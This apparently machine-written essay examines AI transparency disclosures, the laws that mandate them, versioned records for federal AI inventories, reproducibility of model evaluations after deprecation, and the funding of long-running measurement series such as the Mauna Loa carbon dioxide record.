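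The researchers could have measured the effect of the new indicators by also scoring the nine returning companies on the old ones. This would have added 900 scoring decisions to the 1,300 they made, plus the work of gathering the information. Because they did not do this, the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier years.

Participation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted (74%) agreed to submit a report. In 2025, only 7 of 23 (30%) did. The researchers contacted a different set of companies in 2025, but two of the nine returning ones, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists no edition after December 2025, so it does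 not yet show whether participation has recovered.

### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Cases in which a company published a fact one year and withheld it the next are clearer evidence than the averages, which can also shift when the list of companies or the scoring standard changes. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its flagship model had taken $6.00 \times 10^{23}$ calculations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, and had emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For its 2025 flagship it gave none of these figures, writing instead that its computing providers had sustainability programmes, and it stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, which it had earlier identified as Microsoft, and published much less about how it enforced its usage policy.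 Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

Some of the cases that Wan and colleagues present are less convincing than others. Meta lost a point for hardware because it no longer gave the number of chips it had used, but it did give the total chip-hours, 7.38 million, which are more useful for estimating the computing power behind the model. Mistral lost a point because its 2024 flagship was open and its 2025 flagship was closed, but this change partly reflects which model was counted as the flagship.

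These examples were selected, so they can't show how common such losses were. Counting the points gained and lost on the nine unchanged indicators would come closer to properly linking the editions, since those indicators work like anchor items. The measure would still be coarse, because a single disclosure would move a company's score by 11 percentage points.

Old disclosures are easy to garble. The 2025 paper gives AI21's earlier emissions as "2 – 300" tonnes, and readers can correct this only because the 2024 paper is still available.

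### What the laws require companies to publish

Voluntary disclosure can stop whenever a company's interests change. California's SB 53 was the first US state law to require disclosures specifically about frontier AI. It applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York, Illinois and the EU have their own requirements.

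| Law | What the public gets | How often | What only officials or auditors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework from large developers; a transparency report on each frontier model | Framework reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days; report by the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
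| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and model reports, broadly on California's pattern | Yearly review and with new models | Incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework; from 2028, information from an independent audit | Audit every year | Evidence that the auditor inspects |
| EU, AI Act, for general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training | On release, with updates if training continues | Technical documentation, on request |

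A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, the transparency report on each model covers basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. In it, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This consensus makes it more likely that companies will keep publishing frameworks, but it doesn't make the frameworks comparable. Each company chooses its own risk categories, thresholds and tests, so two complete frameworks can have hardly any numbers in common.

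The EU requires AI companies to publish only part of what they document. Wan and colleagues note that its code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Nearly all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign. This summary covers the area where companies scored lowest on the index, earning only 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data.

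### California's law after a year

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment published a year after the law passed, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The review calls the law a critical first step and notes that it has already inspired the New York and Illinois laws.

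The Carnegie review mainly describes unfinished work rather than judging compliance. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The reviewers also want stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI systems that automate AI research. Their inside knowledge of the field comes with some conflicts of interest. One writer now works at the state office that receives companies' reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

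According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official said at an August 2026 hearing that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, a California law. The law therefore produced no public record of one of the best-known AI incidents of its first year.

Verification is the weaker part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their own commitments. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also concludes that disclosure is not enough, and contrasts the law with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and institutional monitoring. These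 critics look right so far, since even the closest check on a published risk report, METR's partly redacted reviews, depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

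### What a lasting disclosure contains

Companies already publish a great deal about each new model in documents called model cards or system cards. But each company arranges its cards differently and changes them between releases. Free Systems' *Model Cards* recasts them as trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence. Outsiders would have less of this work to do if every disclosure had the same fields. An invented entry for one test result might look like this:

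| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Exact version, release date, system prompt and tools |
| Property | Share of dangerous requests that receive material help |
| Result | 32 of 2,300 answers, or 1.4% |
| Uncertainty | 1.0% to 2.0%, a 95% interval for independent prompts |
| Method | Version of the test, number of attempts, grader and marking rule |
| Change since last release | Last result was 2.0%; the new grader gives the old answers 1.7% |
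| Withheld | Wording of the biology prompts, for public safety; next review in 2031 |

The line on changes matters most to a later reader because it shows that half of the apparent 0.6 percentage point fall in the rate came from the new grader. The methods field would also fill a common gap. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test material overlapped with the training data.

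An empty field could mean that the company found nothing, didn't run the test, has no such data or kept the result secret, so each of these needs its own code. In 2024 several companies asked the index's researchers for a "not applicable" option, which yes-or-no scoring did not allow. The 2025 edition partly solved this by giving a point to companies that said they lacked a piece of information and named the business that held it, such as a cloud provider.

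Redactions can create a false trend even when every published figure is correct. Suppose a company tests ten kinds of dangerous request with equal numbers of prompts. The system gives harmful help on 1% of prompts for nine kinds and 11% for the tenth, so the average is 2%. If the company withholds the tenth result next year for security reasons, the average of the published results falls to 1%, although the system has not changed. The company should still publish the average for all ten kinds, and an auditor who can see the missing result should confirm it.

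SB 53 lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is a good rule for a single report, but five years is short for a long series of reports. A company could delete the material it redacted in 2026 before anyone asked for it in 2036. Each redaction should have its own reason and review date, since a general statement at the front doesn't show which reason applies to which redaction.

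Financial reporting took decades to reach this kind of uniformity. O'Reilly recounts in *One Year Later* (2025) that after the crash of 1929, US laws required companies that sold shares to the public to report regularly in a standard format, but left the details to accountants. In 1973 the profession centralised that work in the Financial Accounting Standards Board. O'Reilly wants something similar for AI. His AI Disclosures Project admits that it "didn't get very far" at first, because it was hard to agree on a standard language for such a new technology. It then turned to the measurements that technology companies already keep in logs and dashboards to run their business. This is a sensible place to start, because a figure that managers need every week costs little extra to publish. But these measurements may leave out harms that managers have no commercial reason to watch, and a law would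 have to add fields for those.

### Different versions for different readers

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic told the index's researchers that 27 of the 100 items were proprietary. Google argued that the amount of computing power used in training, combined with a model's size, design and training data, could reveal its methods to competitors or help attackers. The argument about combinations is reasonable, because a figure that is harmless alone may be revealing when combined with others, so a regulator has to judge each item alongside what the company has already published.

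Security justifies keeping some details secret, but not all of them, because a general description of a company's safeguards doesn't help a thief much. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point.

A disclosure can have several versions. The public would see the result, its uncertainty, an outline of the method and a list of everything withheld. Vetted researchers could see de-identified cases and most of the test material in a secure room. Auditors and regulators would see the full record except for a few details that only specialised agencies need, such as instructions for making a pathogen. All versions should use the same numbering, so that item 14 refers to the same result in each.

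Separate public and confidential versions can fail if material moves quietly from the public version to a confidential one. California's legislature moved the assessments of internal models openly, in an amendment, but a company could move a single table without announcing it. Publishing the number of withheld fields each year, by reason, would reveal such changes. Some confidential material could also become public on a fixed date.

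### Pollution reports and restaurant grades

Disclosure is worth the effort only if it informs later decisions or changes what companies do. The US Toxics Release Inventory is one of the most studied examples. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory doesn't limit those releases. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list throughout fell by nearly half.

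James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first data came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the 40 companies whose stock fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Bad publicity may explain the cuts, but a company with an unusually bad first year would tend to report a better figure later anyway.

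There are other reasons to doubt that the inventory caused the whole decline. It has no data from before 1987, so nobody can tell whether releases were already falling. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. And companies estimate most of their own releases. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared those estimates with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

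Reporting thresholds exaggerate progress too. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 can drop below a threshold of 10,000 and disappear from the data, so a 6% cut looks like a complete one. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that thresholds might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. SB 53 has the same weakness, because a developer that trains a model with slightly fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations may not have to report on it, however capable it is.

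Restaurant hygiene grades once seemed to offer much stronger evidence. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants A, B or C cards to display near the entrance. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. For years, scholars and officials cited the study as proof that simple disclosure could protect health.

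Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result in 2019 with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness fell as the outbreak ended, including in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. When they corrected for this, they no longer found evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Ho had already shown in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners there could learn almost nothing from the grades.

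The studies suggest that companies pay attention to a published number, especially when investors or customers do. But in both cases the reported figures improved more clearly than the outcome people cared about. A test of whether disclosure works for AI would therefore need to measure an outcome the company doesn't report itself, such as injuries recorded by hospitals or losses recorded by insurers.

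### Why some disclosure systems improve and others decay

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure systems in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argue that publishing information changes a company's conduct only if people notice the information, understand it and use it in a decision they were already making. The company must then notice that their decisions have changed and find it worthwhile to respond. A hygiene card at a restaurant door reaches diners while they are choosing where to eat, whereas a long technical report on a government website reaches very few people at the right moment.

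Fung, Graham and Weil expect disclosure systems to decay after launch unless something offsets a political imbalance. A few companies bear most of the costs, so they have good reason to lobby against disclosure and look for loopholes, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people, who seldom organise to defend it. An organised group that uses the information can offset this imbalance, as can companies that gain when their rivals have to disclose, or a crisis that makes gaps in disclosure embarrassing. In a healthy system, coverage widens, accuracy improves and more people use the data.

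US mortgage reporting shows how a disclosure system can improve. A 1975 law made lenders disclose where they made loans. Community groups used the figures to challenge banks that neglected poor neighbourhoods, and in 1989 Congress required lenders to report applicants' race, sex and income as well. Financial reporting also improved after crises, including the crash of 1929 and the collapse of Enron. Fung, Graham and Weil's account of these political forces seems sound, but their evidence about effects is less secure. They counted restaurant grades among the most effective systems, partly because of the Los Angeles study that later failed.

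Business customers are one strong group of users of AI disclosures. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the index because customers had asked about transparency. In 2025 the four companies that sold mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sold to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score. Business customers also mostly want to know about risks to themselves, such as lawsuits over training data, and have less reason to ask about harm to strangers.

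Large consumer companies face weaker pressure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Investors may press harder as AI companies sell shares to the public, because securities law punishes misleading statements. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

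Crises have already put pressure on the rules. The Hugging Face break-in led to a hearing in California within weeks, and the Carnegie reviewers want the state to receive more information about serious incidents. If legislators lower the reporting threshold, AI disclosure will follow the same path as financial reporting. If they don't, and companies' frameworks become vaguer at each yearly review, the system will weaken even though every company files on time.

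The next edition of the index could help show whether legal duties make a difference. The EU now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but not the computing power or energy they used. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the EU's template and expect scores to rise. If the same companies gained 20 points on data and none on computing power, the law would be the most likely reason. If both scores rose equally, something else would probably be the cause. The comparison will be possible only if the researchers leave both sets of indicators unchanged.

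## Keeping records that can be read and compared decades later

Readers can compare two disclosures about an AI system only if they can tell that both describe the same system. The US government's AI inventory shows how hard this can become within two years. A 2020 executive order and a later act of Congress require federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and agencies now answer a questionnaire about each one. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. They found that each release had obscured the previous one, much as new writing covers the old on a palimpsest, a manuscript that has been scraped and reused.

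### Three releases of the US federal inventory

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Fields | 10 | 62 | 36 |
| Identifiers in the public file | Yes | None | New format, missing for 704 entries |
| Impact classes | None | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither | High-impact; presumed high-impact but judged not to be; not high-impact |

Because the 2024 file had no identifiers, Das and colleagues had to match entries by their content. Within each agency, they first linked entries with the same or nearly the same title. For the rest, they calculated a similarity score that weighted the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the name of the office at 8%. An algorithm proposed the best set of pairs, and one researcher reviewed the plausible ones. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system,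 but rejected the match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

This produced 254 links between 2023 and 2024 and 1,332 between 2024 and 2025, but it traced only 150 uses through all three releases. Das and colleagues found no match in 2024 for 64% of the 2023 uses. They don't assume that agencies discontinued all of these, since agencies may have renamed, merged or split some.

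Changes of class mattered because, in 2025, agencies had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 228 became high-impact and 44 did not. Sixteen of the 44 moved to the "presumed" class, which required a written justification. The other 28 moved straight to "not high-impact", which did not require one, and agencies gave no justification for 18 of them.

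The written justifications often explained little. All 32 Justice Department entries in the presumed class used the same sentence, which restated the official definition. One of those entries, for LexisNexis Accurint, described the system's outputs identically in both years. Some of the 44 changes may well have been correct, but the public record usually doesn't show why the agency made them. The true share could be higher or lower than 44 in 272, because entries that agencies had rewritten heavily were harder to match.

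Other answers appeared or disappeared largely within single departments. Agencies had to report in both years whether each of 485 matched uses involved personal information. Of these uses, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one, so a comparison of totals would show a net gain of 12 and miss the 192 changes. The Justice Department accounted for 100 of the gains, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of the losses. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity among the model's inputs. In 2025, it left those questions blank.

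### One entry, three versions

Agencies could have spared researchers most of the matching by giving each use a persistent identifier, a label that stays with the same system in every later release. The label should contain nothing that may change, such as a year or the name of an office, and nobody should reuse it. If a system splits in two, each part should get a new identifier and a link to the old one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already does some of this on its own list, which numbers its entries and gives renamed systems a line beginning "Formerly Known As".

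Each release should also add a new version of an entry and keep the old one. The table applies this to Hurricane Score, a tool that US immigration authorities used to score people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The 2024 and 2025 details come from Das and colleagues. The last version comes from an update the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted in July 2026, as described in FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

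| Version | What DHS published | What the record should add |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 2024 release | Risks of false positives and bias; country of origin among the inputs; a process for contesting the result | The identifier DHS-2408, the date and the version of the questionnaire |
| 2: 2025 release | Risk of false positives only; no mention of country of origin; appeals precluded by law | A link to version 1; whether the tool or only its description changed; the law that precludes appeals |
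| 3: July 2026 update | Retired | The date of last use, the reason and any replacement |

A reader with only the 2025 entry can't know that DHS had named bias as a risk a year earlier. Even with both entries, nobody outside the department can tell whether it removed country of origin from the model or only from the form. The reason for the tool's retirement is also missing. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the tool may not have helped as intended, but this was only a guess.

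When a system changes class, the new version of its record should name the old and new classes, the office that decided and the evidence it considered. It should also have a code showing whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Hurricane Score's move into the high-impact class would get the code for changed criteria, because the government had merged the rights and safety classes. In its July update, DHS moved a border identity tool out of the high-impact class without explanation and erased the risk answers it had already given. Versioned records would have kept those answers in the previous version.

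The questionnaire needs a version history too. The 2024 form asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement, but the 2025 form dropped the question. Without a log of such changes, a later reader could mistake the removal of a question for a change in what agencies were willing to disclose.

### Codes for answers that are missing

Das and colleagues sorted every answer into six states: a substantive answer, "no", "not applicable", "unknown", "withheld" and blank. They recommend that public files also distinguish a late answer from one the rules no longer require. For the question "Can people appeal against the result?", the codes might work like this:

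| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agency checked, and the answer is no | No appeal process exists |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit the system | The tool only sorts satellite images |
| Unknown | The agency doesn't have the answer | Its lawyers haven't decided |
| Withheld | The agency has the answer but hasn't published it | Secret until a review in 2031 |
| Overdue | The agency owes an answer and hasn't given one | The deadline passed in April |
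| No longer required | A change of class or rules ended the duty | Reclassified in 2025 |

The codes narrow the range of later estimates. Suppose a file records whether each of 100 systems allows appeals, with 40 entries marked "yes", 20 "no", 25 "not applicable", 10 "unknown" and 5 "withheld". The question applies to 75 systems, so the share that allow appeals is between 53% and 73%, depending on the 15 missing answers. If the last three codes were left as 40 blanks, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

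### What to store so that others can repeat a test

Besides the register entry, an analyst who wants to repeat an AI test needs to know exactly which model was tested, and a product name may not identify one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. None of the nine developers examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests.

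Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployment with a cryptographic fingerprint, so an evaluator can check years later that the model's files have not changed. The record should also name the host and its settings, because hosts can run the same weights at different numerical precision, which may affect the answers. Only one of the seven hosts in the study disclosed the precision it used for each model.

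The test software can change a result as much as the model can. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, cite a LLaMA model that scored 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU depending on the software. They also reran three models on 14 tests from the HELM suite and compared the answers one by one with the official records, which revealed two problems that could not be seen from the scores alone. On one test, the two runs had used different questions because an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official answers were empty, and the software had marked them all as failures.

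Batzner and colleagues created a common format for such records. Each run gets its own identifier, and its summary can link to a file of prompts and raw outputs. Nobody may alter an accepted record, so contributors address errors by issuing explicit corrections and retractions. The format also marks unreported settings as missing. Such gaps are common, and in 98% of the results collected so far, the platform that ran the model is unknown or absent.

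If a model may disappear, its raw outputs are the most useful thing to keep. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight models identified the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks the hosting service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody could rerun the study as designed. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still examine how the models' answers differed between runs. That analysis excluded one model, which Sarkar had tested before switching on the setting that saved outputs.

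AI graders need the same care. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three graders score the same research proposals. After the upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of proposals the same single score, though it still wrote specific comments about each one, and 59% of the top-scoring group changed. No formula can recover a ranking from identical scores, so an archive needs to keep the old grader, or at least its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that one grader became inaccessible partway through the study. A long-running programme should therefore use at least one grader whose weights it holds.

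The archive should also include the code that extracts a verdict from the grader's text, and a log of what that code did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that making graders debate could change their decisions substantially. Without such logs, nobody can tell whether a change came from the debate or from an error in extracting the verdicts.

### Keeping a model and letting people run it

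Researchers depend on models that companies soon withdraw. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) searched 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these relied on at least one version that its developer had deprecated, and 34.3% on at least one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

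Biomedical papers also often name models that are retired before publication or soon after. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers the 50 models named most often in biomedical abstracts. About 42% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication or due to be retired within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third were published after Anthropic had retired the model.

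Keeping every model online would not be enough to make old results reproducible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies and found only five fit to reproduce. None of the five could be fully reproduced, partly because of deprecated models but also because of missing instructions and code that no longer ran. Dong and colleagues want authors to plan for a model's retirement when they publish. An author could release the raw outputs, report results for a named open-weight substitute, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

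Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its public models and of future models with significant internal use. Including the internal models matters because outsiders may never have tested them. Mowshowitz had seen no comparable step from other AI companies at the time.

Researchers can't test a model if its weights are stored but unavailable for use. Anthropic has retired Claude Opus 3 but still offers it to paying users and, on request, to developers. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

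Storing a model costs far less than running it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary disk. Running the model takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $438,000 for a year but $8,400 for a week. Developers could run old models for a fixed week every year and let approved researchers run new tests on them. This would help with the older models that METR could no longer test when it changed its tasks. Developers would also learn within a year if the old software had stopped working on current machines.

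### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Legal retention periods are much too short for studying slow harms. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality-management records and any certifiers' decisions for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires providers to keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

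Suppose a company launches a hiring system in January 2028, just after these postponed duties start to apply to such systems, and in 2058 researchers ask whether the people it rejected had worse careers. The company could have destroyed the first logs in July 2028 and the documentation in 2038. Losing the logs would do more harm to the study, because the researchers need to know whom the system rejected. The ten years run from the launch rather than the last use, so a system used for 15 years could outlast the duty to keep its documentation.

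Article 18 also doesn't give researchers access to the documents, which companies must keep for national authorities. If a provider goes bankrupt, each country decides how the documents stay available for the rest of the ten years. California requires companies to keep unredacted documents for only five years. To keep these records useful for longer without making companies store them for thirty years, lawmakers could require companies to offer them to a public archive before destroying them.

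### Formats and copies

In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs that needed a special player and computer. By 2002 few working machines were left, and researchers had to write software that imitated the old computer. Text formats such as CSV and JSON are safer because a person can open them and work out their structure. Readers also need field definitions. The 2023 US inventory came without them, so Das and colleagues couldn't tell which questions had been compulsory.

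Nobody can read model weights by eye, so they should come with a written description of the format, a small program that runs the model, and sample inputs with their expected outputs. An engineer in 2056 could use these to check whether a rebuilt version works correctly.

Several copies protect a record much better if someone regularly checks them and replaces any that are lost or damaged. If each of three copies has an independent 2% chance of being lost in any year, and nobody replaces lost copies, there is about a 9% chance that all three will be gone after thirty years. If archivists compare the copies' fingerprints every year and replace any bad copy, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Three copies with one cloud company are not independent, because a single bankruptcy or mistaken command could destroy them all.

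At least one copy of a record should be outside the control of the organization it describes. FedScoop compared DHS's pages with copies at the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, and discovered that the department had renamed and removed inventory entries. Abraham and Bucknall used the same archive to reconstruct what AI companies' documentation had contained up to a year earlier.

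### When the law or safety requires deletion

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, in particular EU data protection law, which generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Data protection law allows longer storage for research and public archives, with safeguards, but this doesn't justify keeping everyone's conversations for thirty years.

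Deletion can also distort a series. Suppose 20 of 1,000 stored conversations (2%) are harmful. If users then have 100 conversations deleted, including 10 of the harmful ones, an analyst who recalculates the rate later gets 10 in 900, or 1.1%. The archive should keep the original totals and add a code for deleted records, with the date and legal ground for each deletion. It can't run a new grader on deleted conversations, so it should run every grader in use on them before deleting them.

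Keeping several copies makes deletion harder, because someone has to find and erase each one. An archive can avoid this by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and destroying the key when the data must be deleted, which makes every copy unreadable at once. But losing a key by accident has the same effect. The encryption also may not stay secure for decades, so it is better to erase the most sensitive material itself.

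Security is a stronger reason to destroy some models. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic should break its promise if a model is dangerous enough, for example if it could help build biological weapons, because thieves might steal the weights or an AI might copy them out. An offline vault would reduce this risk but not remove it, and the vault would have to stay secure for as long as the weights existed. For such a model, an archive could keep the prompts, answers and marks under tight security and record when and why the developer destroyed the weights. Analysts could still use the old answers, but they could no longer test the model on new questions.

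## Keeping the measuring institutions funded and independent

Archives and repeated tests last only as long as someone pays the people who run them. The record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, is probably the best-known long-running data series in environmental science. It has nearly ended several times since it began in 1958.

### Mauna Loa, one grant at a time

Before the carbon dioxide measurements began, two of their backers disagreed about how often to take them. Roger Revelle, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, wanted wide surveys about once a decade, while Harry Wexler, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a continuous record. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) recounts how Charles Keeling, the young chemist who ran the programme, got support from both men. Within a few years, his continuous measurements had separated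 a steady rise from a seasonal cycle caused by plants growing and decaying, which surveys ten years apart could not have done so soon.

Keeling's steadiest support was a string of NSF grants that lasted two or three years each. Funding the record for fifty years with such grants would take about twenty renewals. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the chance of winning all twenty would have been only 36%. Ten-year grants would have needed four renewals, with an 81% chance of winning them all.

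Congressional budget cuts briefly interrupted the record in 1964, and it would probably have ended then if Keeling had not fought for it. In 1965 a Weather Bureau official invited a Swedish specialist to help start a government programme, and later told Keeling he hoped to "relieve" him of tracking the long-term trend. The official reasonably worried about what would happen if Keeling lost interest, but the government had not yet shown that it could do the work. Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials at NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried to move the whole task to NOAA. One funder also demanded that Keeling make two discoveries a year.

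NSF eventually stopped funding the programme. Its yearly budget fell from about $700,000 to $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Physics Today's *Atmospheric monitoring program suffers funding loss* (2013) reports that Scripps asked for donations on Twitter in October 2013.

NOAA built its own programme, and both institutions now measure the air at Mauna Loa side by side. Keeling argued that the record was important enough to justify the duplication. Comparing instruments had already proved useful in the early 1970s, when tests on several kinds of gas analyser showed that all the Scripps readings were 2.5 to 4 parts per million too low. The readings were low because the calibration gases contained no oxygen, which affected the analysers. Keeling corrected the whole series and kept the old calibration gases alongside the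 new ones so that later scientists could link the two.

The two programmes are less independent than they look. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) explains that NOAA gives Scripps an annual grant, runs the observatory and has its staff take samples for Scripps. In 1995, NOAA also took over from Scripps the job of preparing calibration gases for other laboratories. Fewer than 30 people in the world probably do this kind of sustained measurement. Both programmes also have instruments on the same volcano. When it erupted in 2022, lava cut the road and the power line, and both sets of instruments stopped.

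Suppose two hosts maintain a measurement series, each has a 5% chance of stopping in any year, and a surviving host always finds a new partner before the next year. If the risks are independent, the series has a 93% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 21% under a single host. If three of the five percentage points come from a shared cause, such as one agency's budget, the chance with two hosts drops to about 40%.

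In 2025 that shared cause became a real danger. The Trump administration planned to defund the observatory and much of the US greenhouse gas network, according to UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (2025). NOAA was still publishing global measurements in October 2026. It reported an average carbon dioxide concentration of 425.62 parts per million for 2025, according to figures reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026).

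### A disaster database changes hosts

NOAA did end another series, its database of weather and climate disasters that cost the United States at least $1 billion each. It covered 403 disasters since 1980, with more than $2.9 trillion in damage, according to FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*. NOAA stopped updating the database in May 2025, citing changes in priorities, legal mandates and staffing. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Adam Smith, the database's lead scientist, said he had left in April after facing pressure to stop working on it.

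Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired Smith and relaunched the database on October 22, 2025, with the full archive and new data up to June. The group says the methods have not changed. Smith told ABC News that it had replicated all the original data sources and partnerships, Good Morning America reports. The new data cover 14 disasters in the first half of 2025, which caused about $101 billion in damage, so the change of host left no gap in the record.

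The rescue worked because the database combines figures that other organisations collect, the archive was public, and the person who knew the method best was looking for somewhere to continue the work. A network of more than 50 air-sampling stations would be much harder to move. S&P Global quotes a warning that non-profits and academics can't easily reproduce decades of US government data on emissions and climate.

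A new host may also want to improve the series. Climate Central planned to include disasters that cost as little as $100 million, and to count wildfires individually, whereas NOAA had counted a region's fire season as one event. Three fires in one season that cost $500 million each would count as one billion-dollar disaster under NOAA's rule but as none under the new one. Climate Central would have to keep applying NOAA's rule as well to extend the old count.

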